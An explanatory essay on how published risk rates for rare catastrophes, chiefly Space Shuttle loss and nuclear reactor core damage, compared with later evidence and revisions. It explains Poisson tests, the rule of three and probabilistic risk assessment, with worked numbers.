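# How often well-measured catastrophic risk rates were later revised

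## What a measured risk rate is, and what counts as a revision

In the mid-1980s, managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, as the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986). The fleet flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*.

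A number like the managers' is a risk rate, the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Space agencies count per flight, nuclear regulators per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), blood services per transfusion, and people who study earthquakes or volcanoes per year. Governments and companies use these rates when they license a power plant or write a building code, and they usually need them well before the disaster has happened often enough to count. Many of these numbers have since changed, some by a factor of two and some by a factor of a thousand.

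"Expected" here means a long-run average. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) give the example of a plant that loses its outside power supply at a rate of 0.05 per year. The average gap between losses is then 20 years, but any particular gap may be much shorter or longer. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the average gap is 10,000 years, which they call "a theoretical concept". Such a rate is useful in practice for calculating the chance of the event over a period people care about, or for combining with the rates of other events.

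The word "rate" has a second ambiguity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separated frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which is a degree of belief. A published risk rate for a rare disaster is nearly always a belief about a frequency. The published number can therefore change a lot while the frequency stays the same, and most of the difficulty in judging revisions is in telling a change in the estimate from a change in the frequency.

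### Three ways to get a rate

The simplest way to measure a risk rate is to count events and divide by exposure. Feynman described a count by the range safety officer Louis Ullian, who found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Even with a count like this, someone has to judge which past flights resemble the next one. Ullian's count included the first flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding their mistakes. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. Siu and colleagues object on the same grounds to dividing the world's reactor accidents by its reactor-years, because this treats every plant as identical and unchanged since it opened, when in fact plants differ and have changed over time.

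When there have been too few disasters to estimate a rate by counting them, analysts can estimate it with a model. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from a list of things that could set off an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts estimate how often each trigger occurs and use an "event tree" to trace what could happen next in the plant. They use "fault trees" to find the combinations of broken parts that would disable each safety system. For each sequence, they multiply the trigger's frequency by the probabilities of the events that follow, then add the results for all sequences that end in the same harm to get its total rate.

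As an invented example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so a pipe break with no working pump has a rate of 1 in 10 million per year. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a single fault, such as a flooded pump room, disables both pumps. The rate rises about elevenfold, and nearly all of it comes from this shared fault, which a hurried analyst might have left out.

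The method's main advantage is that it uses failures of parts such as pumps and valves, which happen often enough to count, while reactor failures do not. Its basic techniques came from the aerospace programmes of the 1960s and, according to the magazine Resources, were first applied at full scale in a 1975 NRC study of reactor safety. Critics of that study raised an objection that persists today. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it, the worry is about the accidents nobody has thought of, since the true list is infinite and any analysis is finite. Risk that an analysis omits or badly underrates is called unmodelled risk.

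Earth scientists more often extrapolate from small events to large ones. Eruptions become rarer as they get larger, and the decline follows a fairly smooth curve, so scientists can fit the curve where they have data and extend it to sizes where they have hardly any. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) does this on a scale where each whole step means ten times as much erupted material. The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses a related method for earthquakes. According to *What is earthquake hazard?*, USGS assumes in its maps that damaging earthquakes can occur where small ones have. It also uses geological traces of prehistoric ruptures, because otherwise the historical record would get too much weight. This extrapolation goes wrong if the curve bends beyond the data or if many older events are missing from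 the record.

### Return periods and the Poisson distribution

Rates for natural hazards usually come dressed as return periods. The return period is the average time between events of at least a given size, and for rare events it equals one divided by the yearly probability. To get from there to the chance of an event in some stretch of time, analysts normally assume that events strike independently and at a constant average rate. The number of events then follows the Poisson distribution: if the average number over a period is n, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−n) × n^k / k!. The chance of none is e^(−n). With a return period T and a stretch of t years, n is t/T, so the chance of at least one event is

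1 − exp(−t/T).

A 475-year event over 50 years gives n = 0.105 and a chance of about 10%. The figure of 475 comes from the reverse calculation, because engineers wanted the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. USGS describes that level as close to what Californian designers were already using in the 1970s, and its *Earthquake Hazards 201 Technical Q&A* gives the conversion.

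People often misread return periods. Someone living on a 100-year floodplain has a 39% chance of seeing a 100-year flood within 50 years. The chance of at least one 475-year event in 475 years is only 63%, because some periods of that length have more than one and others have none. Rougier and colleagues prefer to publish yearly probabilities, partly because they expect non-experts to interpret "1,000 years" and "0.001 per year" differently, and think the return period, though friendlier, can be very misleading.

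The Poisson assumption also ignores the time since the last earthquake. A fault that ruptured last year gets the same probability as one that has been quiet for three centuries if their average rates match. USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* defends the assumption as a reasonable basis for building codes, but also presents "renewal" models, in which the probability depends on that elapsed time. Switching from one to the other can change a stated probability even if no new earthquake has occurred.

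### How much a clean record can show

When the count is zero, as it often is, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If nothing has happened in n trials, one can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule of thumb in 1983, and Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has a chance p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

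Eypasch estimated how high the true risk could be in published series of keyhole operations where no patient had lost a limb or died from a punctured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the absence of such cases was compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4% or up to 12%.

The rule is hard to satisfy for catastrophic risks, because showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an event. NASA would have needed 300,000 accident-free flights to support its managers' figure this way, or a launch every day for about 820 years. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, analysts counted roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. Even with no accidents, that record would have been too short to show by counting alone that the accident rate was below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Claims of rates that low have to rest at least partly on a model or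 an extrapolation.

The 3/n figure is a ceiling, so it is too pessimistic to use as a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, take a hospital with no preventable deaths from sepsis among 50 patients. The ceiling is 6%, while their own formula for a single best estimate, 2/(5n), gives 0.8%. Comparing the ceiling with a later observed rate would make the risk seem to have fallen steeply when someone had only collected more data.

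### What a confidence interval leaves out

The rule of three is the simplest case of a confidence interval, a range built by a procedure that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The range allows for chance in the sample, which matters a lot when there are few events. Siu and colleagues estimate the rate of core-damaging accidents from the one that occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 American reactor-years. Their central estimate is about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. This range is Bayesian, not a confidence interval, but it also shows how uncertain a rate based on one event is. Its upper end is 80 times its lower end, even without allowing for errors in the underlying assumptions.

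The range holds only if the model behind it is right, which here means that all the plants share one constant rate. More reactor-years would narrow the range but wouldn't make that assumption any truer, so an estimate can become more precise without becoming more accurate. Many old eruptions are missing from Rougier and colleagues' database, so keeping all the surviving records would have given them a narrow range around a rate that was too low. They threw out most of the records and accepted a wider range, arguing that the narrow one "could be seriously misleading".

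PRA results also come with ranges, which express the analysts' uncertainty about their inputs. These ranges can allow for competing models if the analysts include them, but they can hardly allow for an accident sequence that the analysis omits. The stated uncertainty can itself need revising. In earthquake work, Zeng and Petersen found in *Uncertainties in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for a Poisson Earthquake Occurrence Model* that the uncertainty in the rate of strong shaking was often a factor of two or more, much higher than many earlier analyses had assumed.

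### Measuring a revision

The revision factor is the later rate divided by the earlier one, so a factor above 1 means the earlier rate understated the risk. Two Space Shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the factor for NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is around 1,500. For return periods, the factor is the earlier period divided by the later one. If a 1,000-year event turns out to be a 500-year event, the rate has doubled and the factor is 2.

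A small revision factor may not reflect new evidence. If the original estimate was uncertain by a factor of two, a revision by the same factor is unsurprising. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose accident rate has a 90% range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with uncertainty that follows the lognormal, a common skewed distribution. The median is then 1 in 100,000, and the mean is 2.7 times higher. An agency that quoted the median one year and the mean the next would produce a revision factor of 2.7 without changing its underlying estimate.

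A risk estimate can change because the old one was wrong or because the hazard itself changed, for example when engineers fixed a fault or an operator neglected maintenance. If the hazard changed, the old and new estimates may both have been right when they were made. These causes are hard to separate in practice. When Siu and colleagues compared recent accident rates for American reactors with those from older studies, they attributed the differences to both changes in the plants and better modelling, with the two effects combined in the same figure. Evidence about past events makes the cause easier to identify. If geologists find deposits from a previously uncounted eruption, the error must lie in the old estimate, because the volcanoes have not become more dangerous since it was made.

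A rate can also be revised because the definition of the event changed. After Fukushima, one analyst counted 11 reactor accidents worldwide, including several at early and experimental plants, and got a rate of 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Another counted three, treating Fukushima's three damaged reactors as a single event, and got 2 in 10,000. The two rates differ fourfold even though they cover the same history. Definitions can also drift within one organisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration treats a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, but Feynman found that the people certifying the Shuttle's engines had come to count only a complete fracture of the blade, so by their definition no engine had ever failed.

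For each case in the following sections, a responsible body, such as a regulator or a national survey, must have published the number or used it to make decisions, and later evidence must have contradicted it. An accident alone is not enough because, as Siu and colleagues point out, an unlikely accident does not prove that the estimate of its probability was wrong. It also matters how improbable the evidence would be if the estimate were right. If the chance of losing a Shuttle had really been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the Poisson distribution would put the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights at about one in a million, so the estimate was probably wrong. A building has a 10% chance of experiencing its 475-year shaking within 50 years, so this will happen to many buildings even if the estimated rate is correct.

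Choosing cases this way selects for estimates that failed. Many others may have gone unrevised for decades without anyone writing about them, and a collection of failures would look the same whether one in three of all estimates had failed or one in three hundred. Such cases can show how a careful estimate comes to be wrong, and by how much, but finding out how common revision is also requires sets of estimates that were assembled without first checking which ones had failed.

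## The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter with three main engines, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. On 28 January 1986, during the programme's 25th flight, a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of Challenger's boosters, and the escaping flame reached the tank. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because foam insulation from the tank had punctured the front edge of a wing during launch.

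Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. He found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while their managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

### Estimates before Challenger

Estimates for single parts of the vehicle had a similar spread. For the main engines, managers again gave 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, gave 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center gave 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

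Feynman also made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had fixed many of the early faults, but he thought it fair to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he estimated a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, excluding known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

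The boosters got more attention because NASA planned to launch space probes that carried plutonium, such as Galileo, and the government wanted to know the chance of a launch accident. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that the first study identified the boosters as the greatest danger and found a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA replaced this with an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000, or in some cases 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers complained that the substitute had "no quantitative justification at all" and read the launch record as suggesting about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then used 1 in 100,000 in its own analysis.

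Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, describe how early shuttle risk studies came to rely on a guess of this kind. NASA required its analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. Without any formal analysis, the experts put the chance of failure for the boosters, the most dangerous part of the shuttle, at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Early studies that used this figure estimated one loss of the whole vehicle in several thousand flights.

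*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) includes two other early analyses in a chart. The Wiggins analysis gave 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the same range as the booster assumption that Jones describes, and the Weatherwax analysis gave 1 in 35. Estimates available before Challenger therefore ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000, and the highest were closest to the historical record of rocket failures.

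### Estimates after Challenger

When flights resumed in September 1988, NASA officials put the risk at 1 in 50, according to The New York Times (2005). Analysts working on the Galileo launch then estimated a median risk of 1 in 78 for the ascent alone. In 1995 NASA paid for the first attempt at a PRA of a complete mission, which gave 1 in 131. A second, limited PRA in 1998 gave 1 in 234. At the time of the Columbia accident, NASA's stated figure was 1 in 145, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*.

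(Benjamin and colleagues date the first of these PRAs to 1985. This must be a misprint, because Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a 1995 study with a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, and 1 in 131 sits in the middle of that range on a ratio scale.)

The estimates had therefore fallen during a decade without an accident. Some of the fall was justified, since NASA had redesigned the boosters. But the 1995 team also lacked the money to include every component, and assumed that the missing ones added negligible risk.

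After Columbia, NASA built a much fuller model, to which almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others contributed. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, report a mean of 1 in 67 from the 2006 version and 1 in 85 from the 2009 version, with a 90% range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 for the second. By 2011 the figure was 1 in 90. (Benjamin and colleagues' chart gives the full model's results as 1 in 161 to 1 in 90, where 161 is probably a slip for 61.)

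The 2006 result is the most useful for judging the earlier PRAs because it excludes most of the safety improvements made after Columbia. It describes roughly the vehicle NASA was flying when the stated risk was 1 in 145, but its risk estimate is about twice as high. The largest contributor was debris striking the heat shield during ascent, at 1 in 250, which is nearly as high as the 1998 estimate for the entire Shuttle.

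Analysts knew before 2003 that debris could damage the shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a study from the early 1990s that attributed about 10% of the total risk to the tiles under the orbiter. By then only two tiles had failed in flight, one of which had been hit by debris, probably insulation from the tank. But analysts had underestimated the damage that the insulating foam could do to the carbon panels on the wing's edge.

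### Testing the estimates against 135 flights

The flight record is short, but it is enough to distinguish between estimates that differ this much. If the risk per flight is constant and n is the expected number of losses, the Poisson probability of two or more losses is 1 − e^(−n)(1 + n). At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, n is 1.35 and the probability is 39%.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
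|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1998 PRA | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 1995 PRA | 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 28% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| NASA officials, 1988 | 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

The accident record rules out the managers' figure and makes the whole Wiggins range look very doubtful, but it can't be used to choose between the other estimates. It is consistent even with the 1998 figure of 1 in 234. Physical evidence about foam, rather than the number of accidents, showed that this figure was too low.

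Feynman and his colleagues had less data in 1986, with one loss in 25 flights, but it was already strong evidence for the engineers' estimate. The chance of at least one loss by then was 1 in 4,000 under the managers' estimate and 22% under the engineers'. Someone who had thought the managers a hundred times more likely to be right than the engineers should have concluded after Challenger that the engineers were about eight times more likely to be right.

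### Running the final model backwards

The Shuttle's risk changed a lot over thirty years, although the test assumes a constant rate for convenience. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) tried to reconstruct how it changed. She took the latest probabilistic risk assessment and changed it back to match the Shuttle's design at each of a series of milestone flights, but kept everything NASA had since learned about how the parts could fail. Her result for the first flight, in 1981, is therefore the risk that an analyst with full knowledge of both accidents would calculate for the original Shuttle.

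The estimated risk was 1 in 12 at first and rose to about 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger. By this estimate, even the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of ten.

Press reports gave slightly different figures. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) repeated a Florida Today story that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The newspaper was describing an internal NASA study in February 2011, seven months before Hamlin's conference paper, so NASA most likely adjusted the early numbers in between. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, but the risk falls slightly over those first 25 flights in the press figures and rises slightly in Hamlin's.

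Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, rather than falling quickly at first and then more slowly, as engineers usually expect when a new machine is used repeatedly. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the hazards that contributed most to it. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues, which would reduce a risk of 1 in 10 to roughly 1 in 17. Other reductions followed, but in the late 1990s NASA complied with a federal directive to stop using Freon when applying foam to the tank. Debris strikes on the orbiter increased, and the total risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia brought it down by about 35% from its level before the accident.

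The foam episode was a real change in the hazard that nobody had predicted. A PRA that was correct in 1996 would have been wrong a few years later without any error in the analysis. Hamlin adds that risk can rise when managers trade some safety margin for more performance.

The series of revisions also reflects how NASA treated its near misses. Hot gas had partly eroded seals on earlier flights. Feynman describes officials claiming "a safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth needed to make a seal fail. The designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so he took the damage as a warning that nobody understood the joint. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, a later Bayesian analysis showed that the near misses before Challenger could have supported a much higher risk estimate.

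If the risk had been 1 in 10 on every flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss would have been only 8%. NASA may have been lucky, but the reconstruction may also be somewhat too high, since it comes from a model and the first 25 flights alone are too few to establish the rate.

### What a good analysis would have missed

Hamlin's figures use knowledge that nobody had in the 1980s, so it would be unfair to call an old estimate wrong for lacking it. John Shannon, then the Shuttle programme manager, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time". Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out how much could have been known. They took Hamlin's list of accident scenarios for the first flight and changed the risks of two, ascent debris and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor. They replaced the high values that reflected the accidents with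 the values that NASA assessed decades later, about 1 in 940 for debris and 1 in 1,500 for the motors. This lowered the total risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42.

Repeating this for later flights gave a second curve, showing what a detailed PRA might have predicted at each date if the accidents had not happened. Just before the 25th flight, in January 1986, the true risk was about five times this prediction. Hamlin put the true risk at around 1 in 10, so a good PRA at the time would have given roughly 1 in 50. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, the true risk was about three times the prediction.

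The factor of five depends on how reliable analysts in 1986 would have thought the boosters were. Benjamin's substitute values assume they would have rated the motors as highly as NASA did after the redesign. An analyst who respected the record of earlier rockets would have rated them lower. Feynman thought special care might bring a solid rocket's failure rate to a little under 1 in 100. Using 1 in 100 for each of the two boosters on the first flight raises the predicted risk from 1 in 42 to about 1 in 23, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 3.5 to about two.

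Other considerations push the factor up. The rest of the model draws on thirty years of experience with engines, power units and heat shields, which no team in the 1980s could have had. The method can also reveal only hazards that eventually destroyed a Shuttle, so both curves omit any that stayed hidden for all 135 flights. Groen (2011), in *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*, a presentation from NASA's safety office, similarly notes that most of the risk in a new design comes from what engineers have not yet verified, and that many accident scenarios cannot be modelled explicitly. Five is best treated as a rough figure for one vehicle, and there are good reasons to think it could be two or ten.

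### Whether 1 in 100,000 was ever a measurement

According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress in March 1986 that the figure of one failure in 100,000 uses was a "design objective", which NASA reached by engineering judgment and not by calculation. A federal safety panel had put booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on the record of 1,903 earlier launches. Silveira objected that this ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins on rockets that carry people.

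He was right that old uncrewed rockets were an imperfect guide to the Shuttle. But the panel's figure was already far lower than the 1 in 50 that Feynman thought reasonable for mature rockets, and its members said the data could not support a lower one. The argument that the boosters were better than their predecessors could justify some reduction, but NASA didn't have the test results needed to justify a reduction of a thousandfold or more.

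The figure of 1 in 100,000 was also inconsistent. NASA managers used it for both the main engines and the whole vehicle, and the agency used it for the boosters as well, but the risk to the vehicle is at least the sum of the risks from its separate parts. NASA did not add up those risks before Challenger. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes NASA's methods as largely qualitative. Engineers listed the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and wrote a justification for flying with each one. The list grew from 2,369 items to 4,686 in the review after the accident, but it did not produce a probability for the flight.

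NASA had tried to calculate such probabilities during the Apollo programme of the 1960s and disliked the results. Jones reports that one analysis gave a chance of success below 5%, and that NASA's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Silveira said the agency threw the study away. Paté-Cornell and Dillon think the Apollo figures were much too pessimistic because the analysts had used cautious values for each subsystem instead of averages. Astronauts then reached the Moon and returned, which seemed to discredit the method as well as the numbers. NASA began the Shuttle programme with a reason to distrust such calculations and, in Jones's view, tended to estimate the risk at whatever level people would accept.

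So the thousandfold error was in a target that managers quoted as if it were an estimate. The number still mattered, because NASA used it in the safety analysis for its plutonium-carrying missions, and the White House relied on such analyses to decide whether to approve those launches. But the error is poor evidence of how wrong a careful measurement can be. Better comparisons are the stated risk of 1 in 145 that became 1 in 67 after Columbia, and the 1 in 50 that a good analysis might have given before Challenger, when the risk was nearer 1 in 10.

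## Core damage in nuclear reactors

In 1975 the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors, led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Unlike the figure that NASA's managers quoted, this estimate was calculated. Experience since then suggests a rate three to eight times higher, depending on which accidents one counts.

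A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the fragments of split uranium atoms are still decaying. Pumps have to keep supplying water to the fuel. If they stop for long enough, the water boils away and the fuel melts. The core damage frequency is the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per reactor-year.

### Fault trees and common causes

At each branch of an event tree, the analyst needs the probability that a safety system fails, and gets it from a fault tree. Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The analyst writes a failure at the top, such as "no backup power", and lists what could cause it. If any one cause is enough, the causes meet at an OR gate and their probabilities roughly add. If all of them must occur together, they meet at an AND gate and their probabilities multiply,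 as long as they are independent. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until every branch ends in a part with a known failure rate.

Safety systems have backups, so their fault trees have many AND gates, which multiply probabilities and quickly produce small results. In 1966 General Electric estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure in its reactors at one in a million per year. According to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014), the company assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years and multiplied the three probabilities.

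The company made a much stronger claim about the system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. It put the chance of that system failing at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, used 1 in 1,000. According to Wellock, the staff argued that a fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all the redundant parts together, and that one such defect had already knocked out the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Much later, Idaho National Laboratory used failure data from 1984 to 1995 to estimate that the system in General Electric's reactors would fail 5.8 times in a million when needed, assuming the operators did not step in. By that estimate, the company's figure was too low by a factor of more than two billion, and the staff's was too high by a factor of about 170. The laboratory's figure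 was also lower than other past estimates, mostly because failures that disable several parts together, known as common-cause failures, had proved rarer than analysts had assumed.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes, for illustration, that each has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of 12 failing in the same year is about 1 in 100 billion. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled 12 of the 13 generators at once. The fuel in three reactors melted. The earthquake was larger than Japan's national hazard map had allowed for in that area.

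Modern PRAs allow for common causes, usually by assuming that a certain fraction of a component's failures will also affect its backups. That fraction can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. If one in a hundred of Raju's generator failures had a cause that disabled every generator, the chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 1,000, or a hundred million times his figure for independent failures. The fraction is also hard to measure, because shared failures are rare and have causes as different as a flood and a bad batch of relays.

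Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, point out that a PRA also assumes triggers are independent of the state of the safety systems. It multiplies the rate of triggers by the share of the time that the protections are out of action, which is right only if triggers are equally common whether or not the protections are working. For example, if a safety system were down for maintenance 1% of the time, and the work made a trigger five times as likely, the true accident rate would be nearly five times the calculated one. Wortman and colleagues conclude that calculated core damage frequencies are too low and that regulators should stop using them. But the error could also go the other way, such as when operators put off maintenance because a storm is coming, so its direction and size have to be checked plant by plant.

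### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had wanted a credible accident probability for years. In 1957 its researchers estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but their only estimate of its likelihood came from a poll of experts, who suggested about one in a million per reactor-year. When the AEC updated the work in the mid-1960s, one contractor estimated that the chance of a major accident was at most 1 in 500 per year of operation. A second estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million billion. Wellock reports that the AEC's staff judged these numbers useless and that the agency did not publish the update.

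Rasmussen's project began in 1972 and took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The result, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), covered the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States. It gave the 1 in 20,000 figure for a core melt, and its charts put the uncertainty in accident probabilities at a factor of five either way. At that rate, the 100 reactors that the industry expected to be running by about 1980 would have an average of one melt every 200 years. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

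The team noted that American plants of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, this meant a rate below about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. The team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was about 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference came entirely from the model. The team conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it "unlikely that an accident was overlooked" that would change the overall risk much.

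Critics attacked the report, and in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method and called the study a substantial advance. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low but was sure the error ranges were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and the team's inability to quantify common-cause failures. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC history named after the study's report number, adds that the group found the treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error inadequate, and that the study considered only accidents at full power.

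The NRC accepted these findings. In a January 1979 policy statement, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident. It offered no replacement figure but still supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while the controls showed it as closed. At the study's rate, the chance of a melt at at least one American plant in the three and a half years since publication had been about 1%. Yet the accident helped restore the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had been the first to find that small leaks of coolant were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis group, said decades later that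 the study's frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences.

Benjamin and colleagues, who used the reactor record as a guide to safety margins for spacecraft, are more critical of the study. They attribute Three Mile Island mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which the study did not include when estimating the chance of losing emergency cooling. The two views are compatible, since a team can identify the right kind of accident and still underestimate its probability.

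### Counting the accidents

Every count includes Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues count only these three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) also count a 1967 accident at a power reactor near Dumfries in Scotland, which gives four in 14,766 reactor-years, or one per 3,700.

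Raju leaves out Dumfries but includes three accidents in which a smaller part of the fuel melted, at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. He also counts Fukushima's three damaged reactors separately, which brings his total to eight in 15,247 reactor-years, or 1 in 1,906. If Fukushima counts once, his rate is 1 in 2,541. There is no official list of which accidents to count, because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not keep a full public record of them.

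All these counts end in 2011 or soon after. With about 440 reactors operating, the world total has grown to roughly 21,000 reactor-years by late 2026, and no power reactor is known to have melted down after Fukushima. The table gives the chance of at least as many accidents as each count includes if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, first for the original period and then up to 2026. For a count of three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, the expected number n is 0.75, and the Poisson chance of three or more is 1 − e^(−n)(1 + n + n²/2), or about 4%.

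| Accidents counted | Original rate | Chance at 1 in 20,000 | Rate to 2026 | Chance at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the best-known accidents) | 1 in 5,000 | 4% | 1 in 7,000 | 9% |
| 4 (the same and Dumfries) | 1 in 3,700 | 0.7% | 1 in 5,300 | 2% |
| 6 (with partial melts, Fukushima once) | 1 in 2,541 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 8 (the same, Fukushima as three) | 1 in 1,906 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 70,000 |

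The last row makes the evidence against the study look stronger than it is. Raju is right to count three reactors to calculate the rate per reactor, since all three contributed operating years to the total. But the Poisson test assumes independent events, and one tsunami wrecked all three, so the row with six accidents is the fairer version of his list for this test. That row is still strong evidence against a worldwide rate of 1 in 20,000, while the three-accident row is inconclusive.

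The original rates were also somewhat high because of when people calculated them. Interest in the subject peaked after Fukushima, and a count that stops just after an accident tends to overstate the rate. Fifteen years without another core melt have lowered all four rates by more than a quarter, but they don't prove that reactors have become safer. Even if Rose and Sweeting's rate of 1 in 3,700 still held, there would have been about an 18% chance of no core melt between Fukushima and 2026.

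Lesser accidents are common enough to show a trend, but the trend depends on which list of accidents is used. Rose and Sweeting used a set of 99 incidents and accidents and found that the yearly rate per reactor fell from about 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. A shorter list from The Guardian showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years.

A more basic objection to the comparison is that Rasmussen's team never claimed to describe the world's reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no American counterpart, and the reactors at Saint-Laurent and Dumfries were cooled by gas instead of water. Siu and colleagues' American record has one core-damaging accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be 17%, so the American record alone can't show that the study was wrong.

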